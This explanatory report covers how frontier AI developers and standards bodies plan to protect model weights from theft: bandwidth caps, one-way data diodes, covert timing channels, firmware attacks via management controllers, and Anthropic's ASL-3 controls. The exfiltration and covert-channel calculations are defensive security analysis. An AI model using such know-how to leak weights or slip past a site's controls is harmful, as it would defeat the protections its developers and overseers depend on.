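Under the draft, all outside data goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools screen the data there, and anything suspicious goes into quarantine until a person has reviewed either all of it or a representative sample. The company records which version of the screening tool checked which data, so that it can rescan old data with a better tool.

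The amount of review could grow quickly. If the tools flag only one document in 10,000 from a collection of a billion, staff would have 100,000 documents to review. At five minutes each, that would take four people about a year. The company can set the tools to flag fewer documents, but more attacks will then get through.

Screening may also miss an attack. Thiergart and colleagues consider reliable detection an unsolved research problem and today's methods insufficient against a sophisticated attacker. They require companies to isolate incoming data and to fund research into detection, though they don't know whether that research will succeed. A builder can provide the staging area, with its own entrance and network, but nobody yet knows how well the screening done there will work.

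### Training in more than one place

Some developers want to train one model across several sites because a single site may not get enough electricity. The SL5 draft makes this very difficult.

Machines training a model together repeatedly exchange gradients, which are numbers used to adjust the weights, one for each parameter. For a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per number, an uncompressed exchange would come to 2 terabytes, as much as the weights themselves. Within a cluster, this exchange happens at nearly every training step, often within seconds. Under a cap of 1 megabit per second, it would take 185 days, the same as the theft. Because the cap applies to all data, raising it enough to allow gradient exchange across the boundary would also allow the weights to be stolen just as quickly.

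Thiergart and colleagues suggest one speculative way round this. Several sites could each run a day of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and then exchange gradients on encrypted drives. Training methods would have to tolerate a day's delay without losing much quality, and the sites would have to be close enough for a daily courier. The draft contains no test of the idea.

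The Task Force is also unsure whether long-distance links can be safe from states, even with several encryption devices in series. Government contractors can use encryption equipment that the National Security Agency has certified to a higher standard than the draft requires, and the Task Force suggests that companies might prefer this equipment if the government cooperates. But better encryption would only protect data on its way between sites, and would not stop an intruder inside one enclave from using the link to send the weights to a less secure place.

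This makes power supply a security question at the design stage. A developer that wants to keep SL5 as an option has to find one site where the whole training run fits, or accept that its largest models will need a method nobody has demonstrated. If it builds three medium-sized sites instead of one large one, it can't merge them later.

### Cost and research speed

The draft does not estimate how much it would cost to implement. Shielded halls, specially designed chips, duplicate encryption equipment and many vetted staff will be expensive, but no published estimate shows whether they would add a few per cent to the price of a site or double it. IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends that US agencies and industry start with a small secure pilot for running finished models, to test the cost and feasibility of advanced measures. The pilot's results would probably be a better basis for a budget than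 scaling up the price of government offices.

The argument for spending early rests on long lead times. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that it could take years even to develop the option of securing some weights against states. A company that prepares now can still decide later not to activate SL5. Writing procedures and talking to chip makers cost little, but a shielded hall is expensive, and it costs the same whether or not the company ever closes off its network.

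The restrictions would affect researchers' work every day. Inside an enclave, they could not open a live model and try a quick change to the code. Coding tools could not look anything up on the internet, and new data would arrive only after screening. For a company that believes it is a few months ahead of its rivals, a slowdown of 10 or 20% could use up much of that lead. The newsletter piece *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes security teams at AI companies as wanting better protection while trying not to slow development.

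The draft answers part of this objection by applying its strictest rules only where the weights are, so researchers can still experiment freely with smaller models and unreviewed code outside the enclaves. The forum post *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* argues for introducing restrictive tools early, so that engineers can complain about the friction and go back to their old methods while the security team improves the tools. If the team waits until the danger is urgent, everyone has to use whatever it can produce in a hurry. This approach works well for software and procedures, which a team can revise in weeks, but badly for a building, unless someone builds a trial version first.

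Thiergart now runs a company called Security Level 5. According to MATS, a research training programme, her team is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. Tests at a mock site could show how much of the cap real research work uses, how often technicians need an escort, and whether a company can close the network within six months.

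## Two facility designs from 2026

In August 2026, RAND described a secure inference data centre (SIDC), which would only use already trained models to produce answers (inference). Restricting what the building does gives a thief fewer ways in. Comer and Young (2026) had presented similar restrictions at MIT in March, in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. Their approach starts from the losses an owner can't accept, whereas RAND's security levels start from a list of attacks.

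### A data centre that only answers questions

RAND wants the SIDC to meet SL5. The design is meant to protect the weights, the algorithms, and users' questions and the model's answers from theft and tampering.

The facility consists of strictly separated partitions, so an intruder who takes over one still has to cross a boundary to reach the next. Data diodes connect the partitions through links that physically carry data in only one direction. In a common optical version, one end has only a light source and the other has only a detector, so no software can reverse the flow.

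The receiver can't confirm that a message has arrived, so the sender has to send data more than once. If a message has 1,000 packets and each has a one in 1,000 chance of getting lost, a single transmission arrives complete only 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Sending every packet twice raises that to 99.9% if the losses are independent, but the duplicates use half the link's capacity.

Protocols, the rules for exchanging messages, govern what may cross between partitions. RAND wants engineers to verify these formally, by proving mathematically that a program or circuit obeys its specification for every possible input. Testing can't cover every input, because even a 64-bit message header has about 18 billion billion possible values, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need 585 years to get through them.

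Such proofs quickly become harder as a program grows. RAND therefore keeps the components minimal and purpose-built, and follows a "concept-to-circuit" method from the overall idea down to the electronics. A gate that can only pass short text messages is much easier to verify than a general-purpose server doing the same job.

### One request, from question to answer

The following path is a simplified illustration built from RAND's elements, with invented names for the partitions.

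| Step | What happens | Can weights leave here? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake | A machine accepts plain text up to a fixed length and rejects everything else | No, it holds none |
| 2. Inward diode | The question crosses to the model partition | No, nothing can travel back |
| 3. Model partition | Accelerators read the weights and compute an answer | Yes, through stray signals, a removed drive or a dishonest technician |
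| 4. Outward diode | The answer crosses to the release partition | Yes, disguised as an answer |
| 5. Release | A gate checks the answer's length and format, then sends it to the user | Yes, if the disguise passes the checks |

The outward diode stops anyone from sending commands back up that link, but it can carry stolen weights as easily as answers. An attacker can also exchange messages with a compromised machine in the model partition by putting commands in questions and reading the replies. The diodes force all this traffic through two checkpoints, so the design's security depends on those checkpoints.

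A proof can establish that the release gate never passes more than 4,000 bytes (roughly 1,000 tokens) per answer, but not that those bytes contain no weights, because the gate can't recognise a few thousand bytes of a compressed and encrypted file. The size limit still helps a great deal. A thief would need 500 million answers to carry out two terabytes, which would take 137 years at 10,000 answers a day, or 34 years if the file were compressed to a quarter of its size. The thief would also need someone on the receiving side to collect the pieces.

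Data can leave a site by routes other than the text it sends out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), identifies three hidden channels on a data centre's outgoing wires: the timing of messages, analogue properties of the signal, and data concealed in the headers that networks use to direct traffic. The researchers designed a gateway to erase these channels so that outside auditors could check a site under a future international agreement. They expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration version.

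A compromised machine could leak an encryption key through the timing of its answers, though this channel is far too slow to leak the weights. If the machine can choose among 16 moments to release each answer, it can send 4 bits per answer. A 256-bit key would take 64 answers, which this site sends in less than a morning. The key would be useful only to a thief who also had an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a backup or an intercepted delivery.

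Administrators at a real site also need a way to configure and repair machines, but a single two-way administrative link into the model partition would let data bypass both diodes. Avoiding such a link is probably one of the main benefits of fixed software, since machines that nobody reconfigures don't need one.

### How much of this exists

RAND says SIDCs can be built today with proven technologies, though in 2024 it thought existing products were inadequate for SL5. SIDCs' narrower purpose probably explains much of the change, because a site with no training, few users and fixed software does not need many of the products that were missing.

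The claim is plausible for diodes and for proofs about small components, but less so for hardware that has to resist a state's engineers after they get hold of it. Gekker and colleagues write that FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic devices, did not explicitly include state attackers in its scope. They report estimates from leading firms that hardware with the necessary tamper resistance will take 18 months to four years to develop. An owner could rely on guards and locked rooms in the meantime, but the site's security would then depend more on its staff.

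The same researchers propose an accelerator that only performs inference. It would keep the weights in one area and the inputs, intermediate values and outputs in another, with fixed pathways between them. It would have no general-purpose commands that an intruder could use to copy the weights. This would address the weakest part of the request path, the model partition, but the accelerator is only a suggested project, so builders cannot order one.

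RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so "proven" applies only to the parts, not the whole facility. Neither the SIDC nor Comer and Young's design appears to have been tested in a built facility. According to MATS's undated profile *Gabriel Kulp*, the RAND fellow is starting to build and test prototypes of secure computing infrastructure, which is a stage before testing a full facility.

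### The price of fixed software and locked doors

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the SIDC unsuitable for general use. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Fixed software conflicts with the usual advice to install security updates promptly. It rules out malicious updates, and an attacker has trouble exploiting a flaw in software that no outside message can reach. But the software that processes questions does receive outside messages. If someone discovers a flaw in it after the site opens, the owner must either run with a known weakness or open the facility to fix it. A similar choice comes up whenever the owner wants a newer model, which in this field may be every few months.

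Restricted access also means leaving some broken machines where they are. If 5% of the working accelerators failed each year and nobody replaced them, the site would lose about 14% of its capacity in three years. The owner can buy spares at the start, but the plans then have to include space, power and cooling for them.

A company with millions of customers needs a different approach. Irregular and Anthropic have published a white paper on confidential inference, which protects the model with confidential computing instead of a special building. A company could use this method in many data centres, but would have to trust the chips much more than the owner of an SIDC does.

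### Why training does not fit

Inference only reads the weights, so an inference chip can have a one-way path from the weights to the calculation. Training continually rewrites the weights, so a training chip also needs a path back. A training site also has to save checkpoints, so the weights keep moving between memory and storage.

The software is a second obstacle. An inference program can stay the same for months, but researchers often change their training code and want detailed measurements from a run before deciding what to change next. Fixed software and strict output limits would prevent both.

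Both problems get worse with scale. If each accelerator has 200 gigabytes of memory, ten have just enough to hold a two-terabyte model, so a useful inference site could fit in one well-shielded room. If one of its machines breaks, the others can keep serving requests. A training run, by contrast, uses thousands of machines that depend on one another, takes in enormous amounts of data and needs technicians almost every day.

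An SIDC therefore protects a model only from the day it arrives. If the developer trained it at a site with ordinary security, a state can steal it there without getting past the diodes. A developer could still use the design at a training site by putting an SIDC next to the training hall and moving finished models into it without sending them across the country.

### Starting from losses

Comer and Young used system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it for complex systems such as aircraft, where an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. She and Young later adapted it to security.

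An STPA team first names the losses the owner cannot accept, then works out which states of the system could lead to them. It turns each of those states into a constraint on people or machines. The team draws a diagram of who controls what, including managers, technicians and computers, and identifies when each command could cause harm.

Take the release gate from the example above. One loss is that a foreign state obtains a working copy of the model, and a second is that users can't get answers when they need them. The gate's command is "release this answer", and STPA considers four ways in which it could go wrong:

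| Fault in the command | What could happen | Possible constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The gate doesn't give it | Users get no answer in an emergency | A second gate takes over |
| The gate gives it when it shouldn't | Weights leave disguised as an answer | Strict limits on size and format |
| The timing is wrong | The gate releases data before the check is complete | The check physically controls the exit |
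| It lasts too long | The gate stays open after the answer ends | The gate closes after a fixed number of bytes |

Writing the last column doesn't require knowing how an attacker would break the gate. The same constraints cover programming errors and mistakes by a tired administrator.

Comer and Young adapted the procedure to an AI data centre that faces a state attacker. They wrote down the steps of the site's work and a generic architecture, aggressively removed steps and features it could do without, and defined how each remaining controller should behave. They repeated this several times and then settled five trade-offs between the site's mission and its protection:

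| Question | Decision | Likely cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| System availability | Delay-tolerant, intermittent | No instant answers around the clock |
| Software and connectivity | Fixed software, no networking | No remote updates or repairs |
| Design approach | Custom, special-purpose | Fewer ready-made products to buy |
| Material flow | Restricted physical inputs | Slower delivery of parts and new models |
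| Human presence | Minimal on-site presence | Fewer repairs |

The costs in the last column are inferences. Comer and Young list their choices but not the options they rejected, the losses they started from or the cost of each choice, so a reader can't tell how close any decision was.

Their decisions resemble RAND's three operating restrictions, but the resemblance is weak evidence that the restrictions are right. The two projects may well share ideas, because Comer is a security researcher at RAND who spent 12 years supporting US government cyber operations, according to RAND's staff profile, *Steven F. Comer*. One important difference is how readily the site answers. A site that answers intermittently and after a delay would suit intelligence analysis but would be a poor choice for the emergency response that RAND has in mind.

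Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to general-purpose systems has "limited upside". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* gives this some support. Its main finding is that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training. But better controls might also solve that problem. RAND takes this approach for SL3, but SL3 doesn't cover attacks by states, where the case for a special-purpose building is strongest.

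The presenters also say that agreeing on a strategy first saves executives money and time, "2 days vs 2 months". They report no comparison with a team that used another method, so the figure is an impression. Anyone who wants to repeat the exercise will get more use from the presenters' admission that they needed subject experts to make the analysis accurate, and a facilitator because they departed so far from the standard procedure.

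### What each starting point misses

Designers can use a list of attackers to decide how strong a defence has to be. "Nobody may remove a drive" is a sound constraint, but it doesn't specify which attackers the lock must stop, and a lock that stops an amateur won't stop a team with a year to prepare. Comer and Young specified a state attacker before they began, so their method complements a threat baseline rather than replaces it.

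An attack list can only include attacks someone has thought of. It also depends on what the owner wants to protect, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had to add six attacks when they turned from weights to research methods. A list of losses has the same problem one step earlier, because a team that lists theft but forgets sabotage may design excellent protection against theft for a model that someone has already altered.

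Analysts who begin with losses may also overlook technical attacks they have never seen. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) suggested adding red teaming, in which a group of experts plays the attacker, to the security version of STPA for AI systems. Their examples of attacks included malicious prompts, poisoned training data and patterns placed in a scene to make a model misclassify it. An ordinary control diagram would show a prompt entering the model but might not show that the prompt can be an attack.

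### Checks on the drawings

Both approaches give a reviewer something to check before construction. For a site like the SIDC, the reviewer can trace which way data can flow through every connection that crosses a boundary, including those for power, cooling and fire alarms. A firewall that software could reconfigure doesn't count as a diode. The reviewer can also read the specification behind each proof. If the specification covers the size of an answer but not its timing, the timing channel remains open even though the proof is correct.

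A reviewer can use the analysis of losses for a different check. Each loss should lead to at least one constraint, and each constraint to a named component or person. If the owner lists sabotage as a loss but nothing in the plan prevents anyone from altering the stored weights, the reviewer can see the gap on paper. The reviewer can then take RAND's attack list and ask which feature would stop each attack, and whether one compromised supplier could disable several of those features at once.

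Deliveries and waste need the same attention as cables. The plans should show how new models get in, who opens the packages, and what happens to a failed drive that still holds weights. If the owner returns the drive to the manufacturer under warranty, the weights could leave the site with it. A shredder inside the secure area would prevent that, and it needs a room on the floor plan.

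## The NIST draft on AI data centre security

Researchers outside government wrote the SL3 controls, the SL5 draft and the two facility designs. A permit office or government buyer could rely more easily on an official standard. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, in a passage about military and intelligence sites that have to resist attacks by the most capable states.

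NIST published its first contribution, Guo and Tomlinson's draft SP 800-239, on 27 July 2026. The public had until 25 September to comment, and NIST does not appear to have published a revised version since.

### Threats without controls

NIST first published a study of architecture and threats for scientific supercomputers (SP 800-223) and then an overlay of controls (SP 800-234). For AI data centres, it has drafted only the study, SP 800-239. The draft describes threats and possible solutions but contains no controls, so it doesn't yet give architects requirements to meet or inspectors grounds to fail a site. It also lacks a threat baseline, because it mentions industrial spies and state-sponsored attackers without specifying which of them a site must withstand.

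The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a companion project, though it describes some threats from suppliers and insiders. Guo and Tomlinson use "AI data center" as shorthand for the computing environment, so someone who starts reading in the middle could easily think the advice applies to a whole site.

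### Differences from a supercomputer

Guo and Tomlinson keep the four zones of the supercomputer scheme and work out what AI changes in each:

| Zone | What is new | Consequence for security |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Far more accelerators, of many kinds, each with its own drivers and software | More code to trust, often with too little monitoring |
| Data storage | Vast stores of raw files; regular exchange of data and models with outside systems | More routes in and out |
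| Access | A gateway for users' requests, and a bigger role for machines that move bulk data | Attackers can hide among legitimate requests |
| Management | Much more logging, monitoring and compliance checking | The site's main chance of noticing a theft |

The machines that move bulk data matter most for theft, because they carry terabytes quickly between outside storage and fast storage inside. A site that only trains models needs no public gateway, but it still has to bring data in. Guo and Tomlinson note in one sentence that some high-security sites can limit the data rate at their gateways in both directions. This resembles the SL5 bandwidth cap, but the draft gives no rate and no method for choosing one.

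Inside the computing zone, machines use remote direct memory access: one machine reads or writes another's memory without involving the other's operating system. That makes training fast, but security software running on the operating system can't see the transfers. The volume of traffic is a further obstacle. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 accelerators and each sends 400 gigabits per second:

100,000 × 400 gigabits per second = 40,000 terabits per second

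A 2-terabyte model is 16 terabits, or 0.4 milliseconds of this traffic, so nobody could notice a copy of the weights moving between racks from its size alone. Sending the same file through a 10-gigabit-per-second exit takes about 27 minutes, so a designer gets more from having few exits and watching them closely than from looking for large transfers between racks.

### Management controllers and firmware

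Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on firmware among the most significant threats. Firmware runs beneath the operating system and has more control over the machine than ordinary security software does.

The main example is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on a server's main board. Administrators use it to restart, monitor and repair the server remotely. It connects to the management zone through its own network and works independently of the server's operating system. It can also change startup settings and install firmware.

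An attacker could get in with a stolen BMC password or through a flaw in the BMC's remote interface, then alter the UEFI, the software that starts the server and loads its operating system. A technician who suspects an infection would normally wipe the machine and reinstall everything, but malicious code in the UEFI can survive this and even replacing the hard drive. When an operator rents out whole servers, one customer could also leave malicious code behind for the next.

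A cluster of 100,000 accelerators with eight per server has 12,500 servers, and so roughly 12,500 BMCs. If the operator misses one in a thousand when installing a security update, about a dozen remain open to attack.

The draft's remedy is a hardware root of trust, a component that nobody can alter after manufacture. It checks the first piece of software before letting it run, that software checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. This detects firmware that an intruder has changed, but not a mistake in firmware that the manufacturer has properly signed.

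The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management network as the most privileged network on the site, isolating it and protecting every path to the BMCs. This may require separate cables and switches, so it belongs in the design drawings. The solutions in the NIST draft include no equivalent recommendation.

### Faults, shared machines and other risks

Some threats in the draft involve no attacker. Defective chips can pass factory tests and then produce wrong answers without reporting an error, which Guo and Tomlinson call silent data corruption. Operators can screen hardware and repeat some calculations to check the results.

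Sharing a site creates other problems. If an accelerator's memory isn't properly cleared between jobs, the next customer may find some of the previous customer's data. Customers want to protect their data and model owners their weights, while the operator has to guard against both groups' software. A developer that trains its models in its own hall avoids much of this, so whether to accept other tenants is a security decision as well as a commercial one.

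The draft also warns that training across several sites exposes the links between them to interception. It offers no specific remedy, although protecting these links is one of the hardest problems for SL5.

The NIST draft's general remedies are familiar. Under a "zero trust" approach, the site checks every user, device and request each time, even inside the network. The draft also says that operators should log requests and answers, and that a person should approve a model before it goes into use. When a machine fails during training, software can repeat just the lost part of the calculation.

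The last recommendation is to build in security, testing and compliance checks from the earliest stages of a data centre's development. Guo and Tomlinson expect this to lower the cost of later repairs, but they give no figures. They also don't propose that anyone outside the company approve the plans.

### The companion project

No draft on buildings, suppliers and staff appears to be public yet. The best guide to what one might cover is a virtual workshop that NIST held with the Defense Department's supercomputing programme on 22 and 23 July, just before it released SP 800-239. According to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026), the purpose was to hear what the field needed and to discuss future directions.

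The NIST (2026) programme includes a talk by Tomlinson on a framework for an AI data centre security standard. One discussion group dealt with control systems, construction, power, physical security and personnel, and another with the supply chain. Together the two groups covered nearly everything that SP 800-239 omits. RAND presented its SL3 controls and Thiergart presented the SL5 overlay. Luis Cosio, also from the SL5 project, presented AI705, which adapts the Directive 705 rules for secure rooms to cover work areas and stray signals at AI sites.

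NIST may borrow from these proposals, but including them in the workshop programme doesn't commit it to any of them. NIST doesn't appear to have published the workshop's results or the public comments on the draft, so outsiders can't tell which objections it will have to answer.

Anyone looking for the next document may also need to search for "super intelligence". A recent executive order told agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The NIST centre where Tomlinson works is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

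### Where existing standards fall short

The Foundation for American Innovation looked for gaps in existing standards five months before NIST published its draft. It considered sites with a single owner that only train frontier models. The standards it surveyed included NIST's general catalogue and its rules for contractors, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and SOC 2, a common basis for outside audits of service companies.

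These standards mostly assume that the traffic worth inspecting enters or leaves the site. In a training cluster, most traffic stays inside, and the networks between accelerators have no points at which to inspect or block it. The standards also don't treat weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical assets in their own right.

Responding to an alarm is also harder, because a security team will find it hard to justify a shutdown when the alarm is ambiguous. If computing time is worth $2 per accelerator-hour, stopping 100,000 accelerators for a day costs $4.8 million.

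An owner can close the gap on assets fairly easily by declaring weights and checkpoints critical and applying the existing controls to them. Closing the gap in accelerator networks requires products that may not exist. The Foundation therefore recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and recording where a training cluster needs a substitute for one of them. It also wants companies to prepare for incidents that ordinary plans omit, such as weight theft or a poisoned checkpoint.

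Two government schemes for cloud computing leave a different gap because they set requirements according to the sensitivity of the government's data. Federal agencies approve cloud services through FedRAMP, which uses controls from the NIST catalogue. The Defense Department has its own impact levels, which run from public information up to information classified as Secret. A company that trains its own model without government data can fall outside both schemes, however valuable the weights are. If it later sells the model to an agency through an approved cloud service, the approval covers the service but not necessarily the training site.

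The best-known standards for data centre buildings concentrate on reliability, so a site could earn the top rating and still be easy to steal from. The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA) certifies data centres against TIA-942, which has four levels of reliability, and has issued more than 1,000 certificates. The TIA plans an AI addendum for mid-2027 that will cover dense cabling, cooling and electricity.

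### A European specification

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, published specification TS 104 033 in June 2026. It applies to the computing platform that hosts AI work, in large data centres and in smaller local installations. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* describes rules that are more definite than the NIST recommendations, such as a ban on remote access to root accounts, which have complete control of a machine.

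ETSI also requires platforms to support secure startup and recovery of interrupted training. Shared accelerators should keep customers' work separate, and models should stay protected in storage, in transit and during processing. One supporting measure ties decryption to particular hardware, so a stolen file is unreadable elsewhere. Another is a "bill of materials" for each model, a verifiable record of how its developer built and trained it.

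A buyer could turn many of these points into a checklist today, which isn't yet possible with the NIST draft. But ETSI's points cover the platform, meaning computing, storage, networks and software, so they don't fill the gap NIST left on securing the building. For example, prohibiting remote root access helps against a distant hacker but doesn't stop a technician from removing a drive.

### What the defence acts require

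Congress's defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Its section 1513 goes further than the NIST draft because it is meant to bind companies.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, requires the secretary of defence to develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of AI systems that the department acquires. The secretary must then change the department's purchasing rules, or take similar action, so that contractors follow the framework. It applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host such systems under an agreement with the department, and it covers source code, training data and methods as well as model weights.

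Security must be proportionate to the risks from theft or tampering, with the most capable systems taking priority. The strictest tier must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, which the government uses for intelligence, military command and related work. This is a much clearer target than anything in the NIST draft. NIST's guidelines don't apply to national security systems without special approval, so the department will probably need other material for the top tier.

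The act doesn't require anyone to review a site before construction. It also applies only to AI that the department acquires, and a developer may sign its first defence contract long after it has built the site.

The act sets no deadline for the framework. The department had to give Congress a progress report by 16 June 2026 but didn't have to publish it. The neighbouring section 1512 requires a security policy for AI inside the department within 180 days, and a report by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025).

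The secretary must also weigh better security against slower AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect the department to favour speed. They cite a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins".

Congress had not finished the act for fiscal year 2027 by mid-November 2026. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. That version includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own bill. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain after Democrats won control of the next Congress.

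The House bill also contains a framework for approving and deploying AI models faster, and would create a team to clear a backlog of changes to the defence purchasing rules (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). The requirements of section 1513 may have to join that backlog.

### How advice becomes an obligation

NIST can't compel private companies to follow SP 800-239. Its guidance becomes binding when an agency includes it in a purchasing rule or contract and a company accepts the terms. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein gives the example of the general NIST catalogue, which contractors have to use under federal purchasing rules and FedRAMP. The firm thinks the new draft could become binding in the same way once NIST finishes it.

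Guidance can also affect companies even when no contract requires them to follow it. NIST is developing a separate profile for cybersecurity and AI, and Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

Procurement is practical because the government can set terms as a customer, without a new regulator. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* lists section 1513 among the wins. The effect could spread beyond defence work, because a developer that has secured its weights for the Pentagon has little reason to keep a less secure copy for everyone else. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) likewise says the rules may help set standards for the wider market.

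But a company can avoid the rules by declining the contract. Basumallik and colleagues mention a serious dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over contract terms in February 2026, so a frontier developer's relationship with the department can't be taken for granted. The department is also an awkward choice to uphold security standards, because it wants the newest models quickly and any delay hurts it.

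Companies also have objections. Wiley Rein notes that the draft describes security as a shared responsibility but places more of the work on data centre operators, and wants NIST to leave companies enough flexibility. The concern is fair when a buyer turns general advice into contract terms. "Rigorously monitored" is sensible guidance for a gateway, but two assessors could disagree about whether a site had achieved it. Specific controls would solve that problem, but they could lock today's technology into a contract that lasts for years.

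Timing is a bigger weakness for new sites. The department's existing certification scheme for contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, began with the defence act for fiscal year 2020 and became final only in autumn 2025. Congress wants the AI framework to extend schemes like this one, which should save some time. If the framework still took almost six years, as the certification did, it would arrive in late 2031. By then, a site designed in 2026 would still have its original walls, though it would probably have replaced its accelerators.

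The government could shorten the wait by publishing the physical requirements first, before it settles the details of software and monitoring. It could also use powers that don't depend on buying a model, such as setting conditions when it leases land for a data centre. A report in August 2026 proposed designating AI as critical infrastructure, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in the lead. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as giving the industry access to federal services, tools and resources. The designation could reach developers that never sell to the Pentagon, but access to this support wouldn't oblige any of them to change a building plan.

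## Security commitments for models already in training or use

While governments work on standards, frontier developers mostly follow security rules they wrote themselves. These rules usually require the developer to test each new model and protect it more strongly if it reaches a set capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

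Nuclear regulators and the officials who accredit secure rooms set the threat to defend against, or the standard to meet, before construction begins. A capability trigger instead requires stronger security once a model shows certain capabilities. By then the site is already running, and the weights have to exist before anyone can test what they do. The owner avoids paying for protection that a weak model never needs, but some of the protection a strong model needs may take years to build.

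### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups protections into AI Safety Levels (ASL). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but could no longer rule it out because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests. The company also wanted to practise using the protections before it needed them, and said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

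One half of ASL-3 deals with users who misuse the model and the other with theft of the weights. The security half contains a threat baseline:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing |
| Corporate espionage teams | Insiders working for a state |
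| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Insiders who have access to systems that process weights, or can request it |
| Employees without such access | |

This standard is close to RAND's OC3 but covers fewer insiders. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, a category that includes anyone who can request even temporary access to the weights, so it doesn't require protection against the employees best placed to steal them.

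Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the standard. Until then, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the weapons threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and they are more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) than through theft. On this reasoning, the few employees who could steal the weights add little to the risk. The argument is weaker if a thief publishes the weights, because many people could then use an unguarded model. Relaxing a baseline just before having to meet it also looks bad, even when the reason is sound.

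The standard does not cover attacks by states because Anthropic expected testing to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. Anthropic considered who would become more dangerous with the model, whereas RAND considers who could steal it. Anthropic's approach makes sense for a single model, but a building will hold several generations of models, and who becomes more dangerous may change with each one.

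### Two-person approval and outbound limits

Anthropic added more than 100 controls for ASL-3. An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A thief who takes over one account can't reach the weights with that account alone, and the security team has fewer legitimate accesses to monitor. This control mainly restricts the employees whom the standard excludes from the threats it covers, so ASL-3 gives somewhat more protection than Anthropic committed to in its baseline.

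Other controls let only approved programs run on staff computers and require extra review of changes to sensitive code. The physical attacks Anthropic considered were mostly on offices and employees. It required partners to have equivalent controls at the sites they run.

The limits on outbound bandwidth are the most unusual part. Anthropic calls them preliminary. To set them, its staff had to learn how data leaves its systems, which has already improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks. The company expects the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult for an intruder who has otherwise broken in. It thinks it may eventually have to move the weights to isolated networks, and treats the limits as preparation for that.

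Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the rate or any test results, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. It has a good reason to keep the rate from attackers. It also sells access to the same models, so it can't tighten the limits as far as the SL5 draft proposes for a model that only researchers use.

Anthropic published its plans for these security measures in October 2024, seven months before activation, and many were already in place by then. The list in Anthropic (2026), a page of updates to the policy, includes permissions, software inventories, fake weights to lure intruders, and sweeps for listening devices. None of these requires a new building. The seven months fit RAND's estimate for adding SL3 controls, so a late trigger can work for this kind of measure.

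### Doubts about compliance

A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, points out that the corporate espionage teams covered by the standard include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three rent out computers to AI developers, so a developer using their computers would have to be secure against its own provider to meet the standard. Anthropic's requirements for partners include protection against insiders, but the public can't see how it checked compliance. A developer that rents computers also has little control over the building that houses them.

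Anthropic's account of the activation lists remaining work, including "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. About 5.2% of its staff worked in security or related roles, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range it had expected to need.

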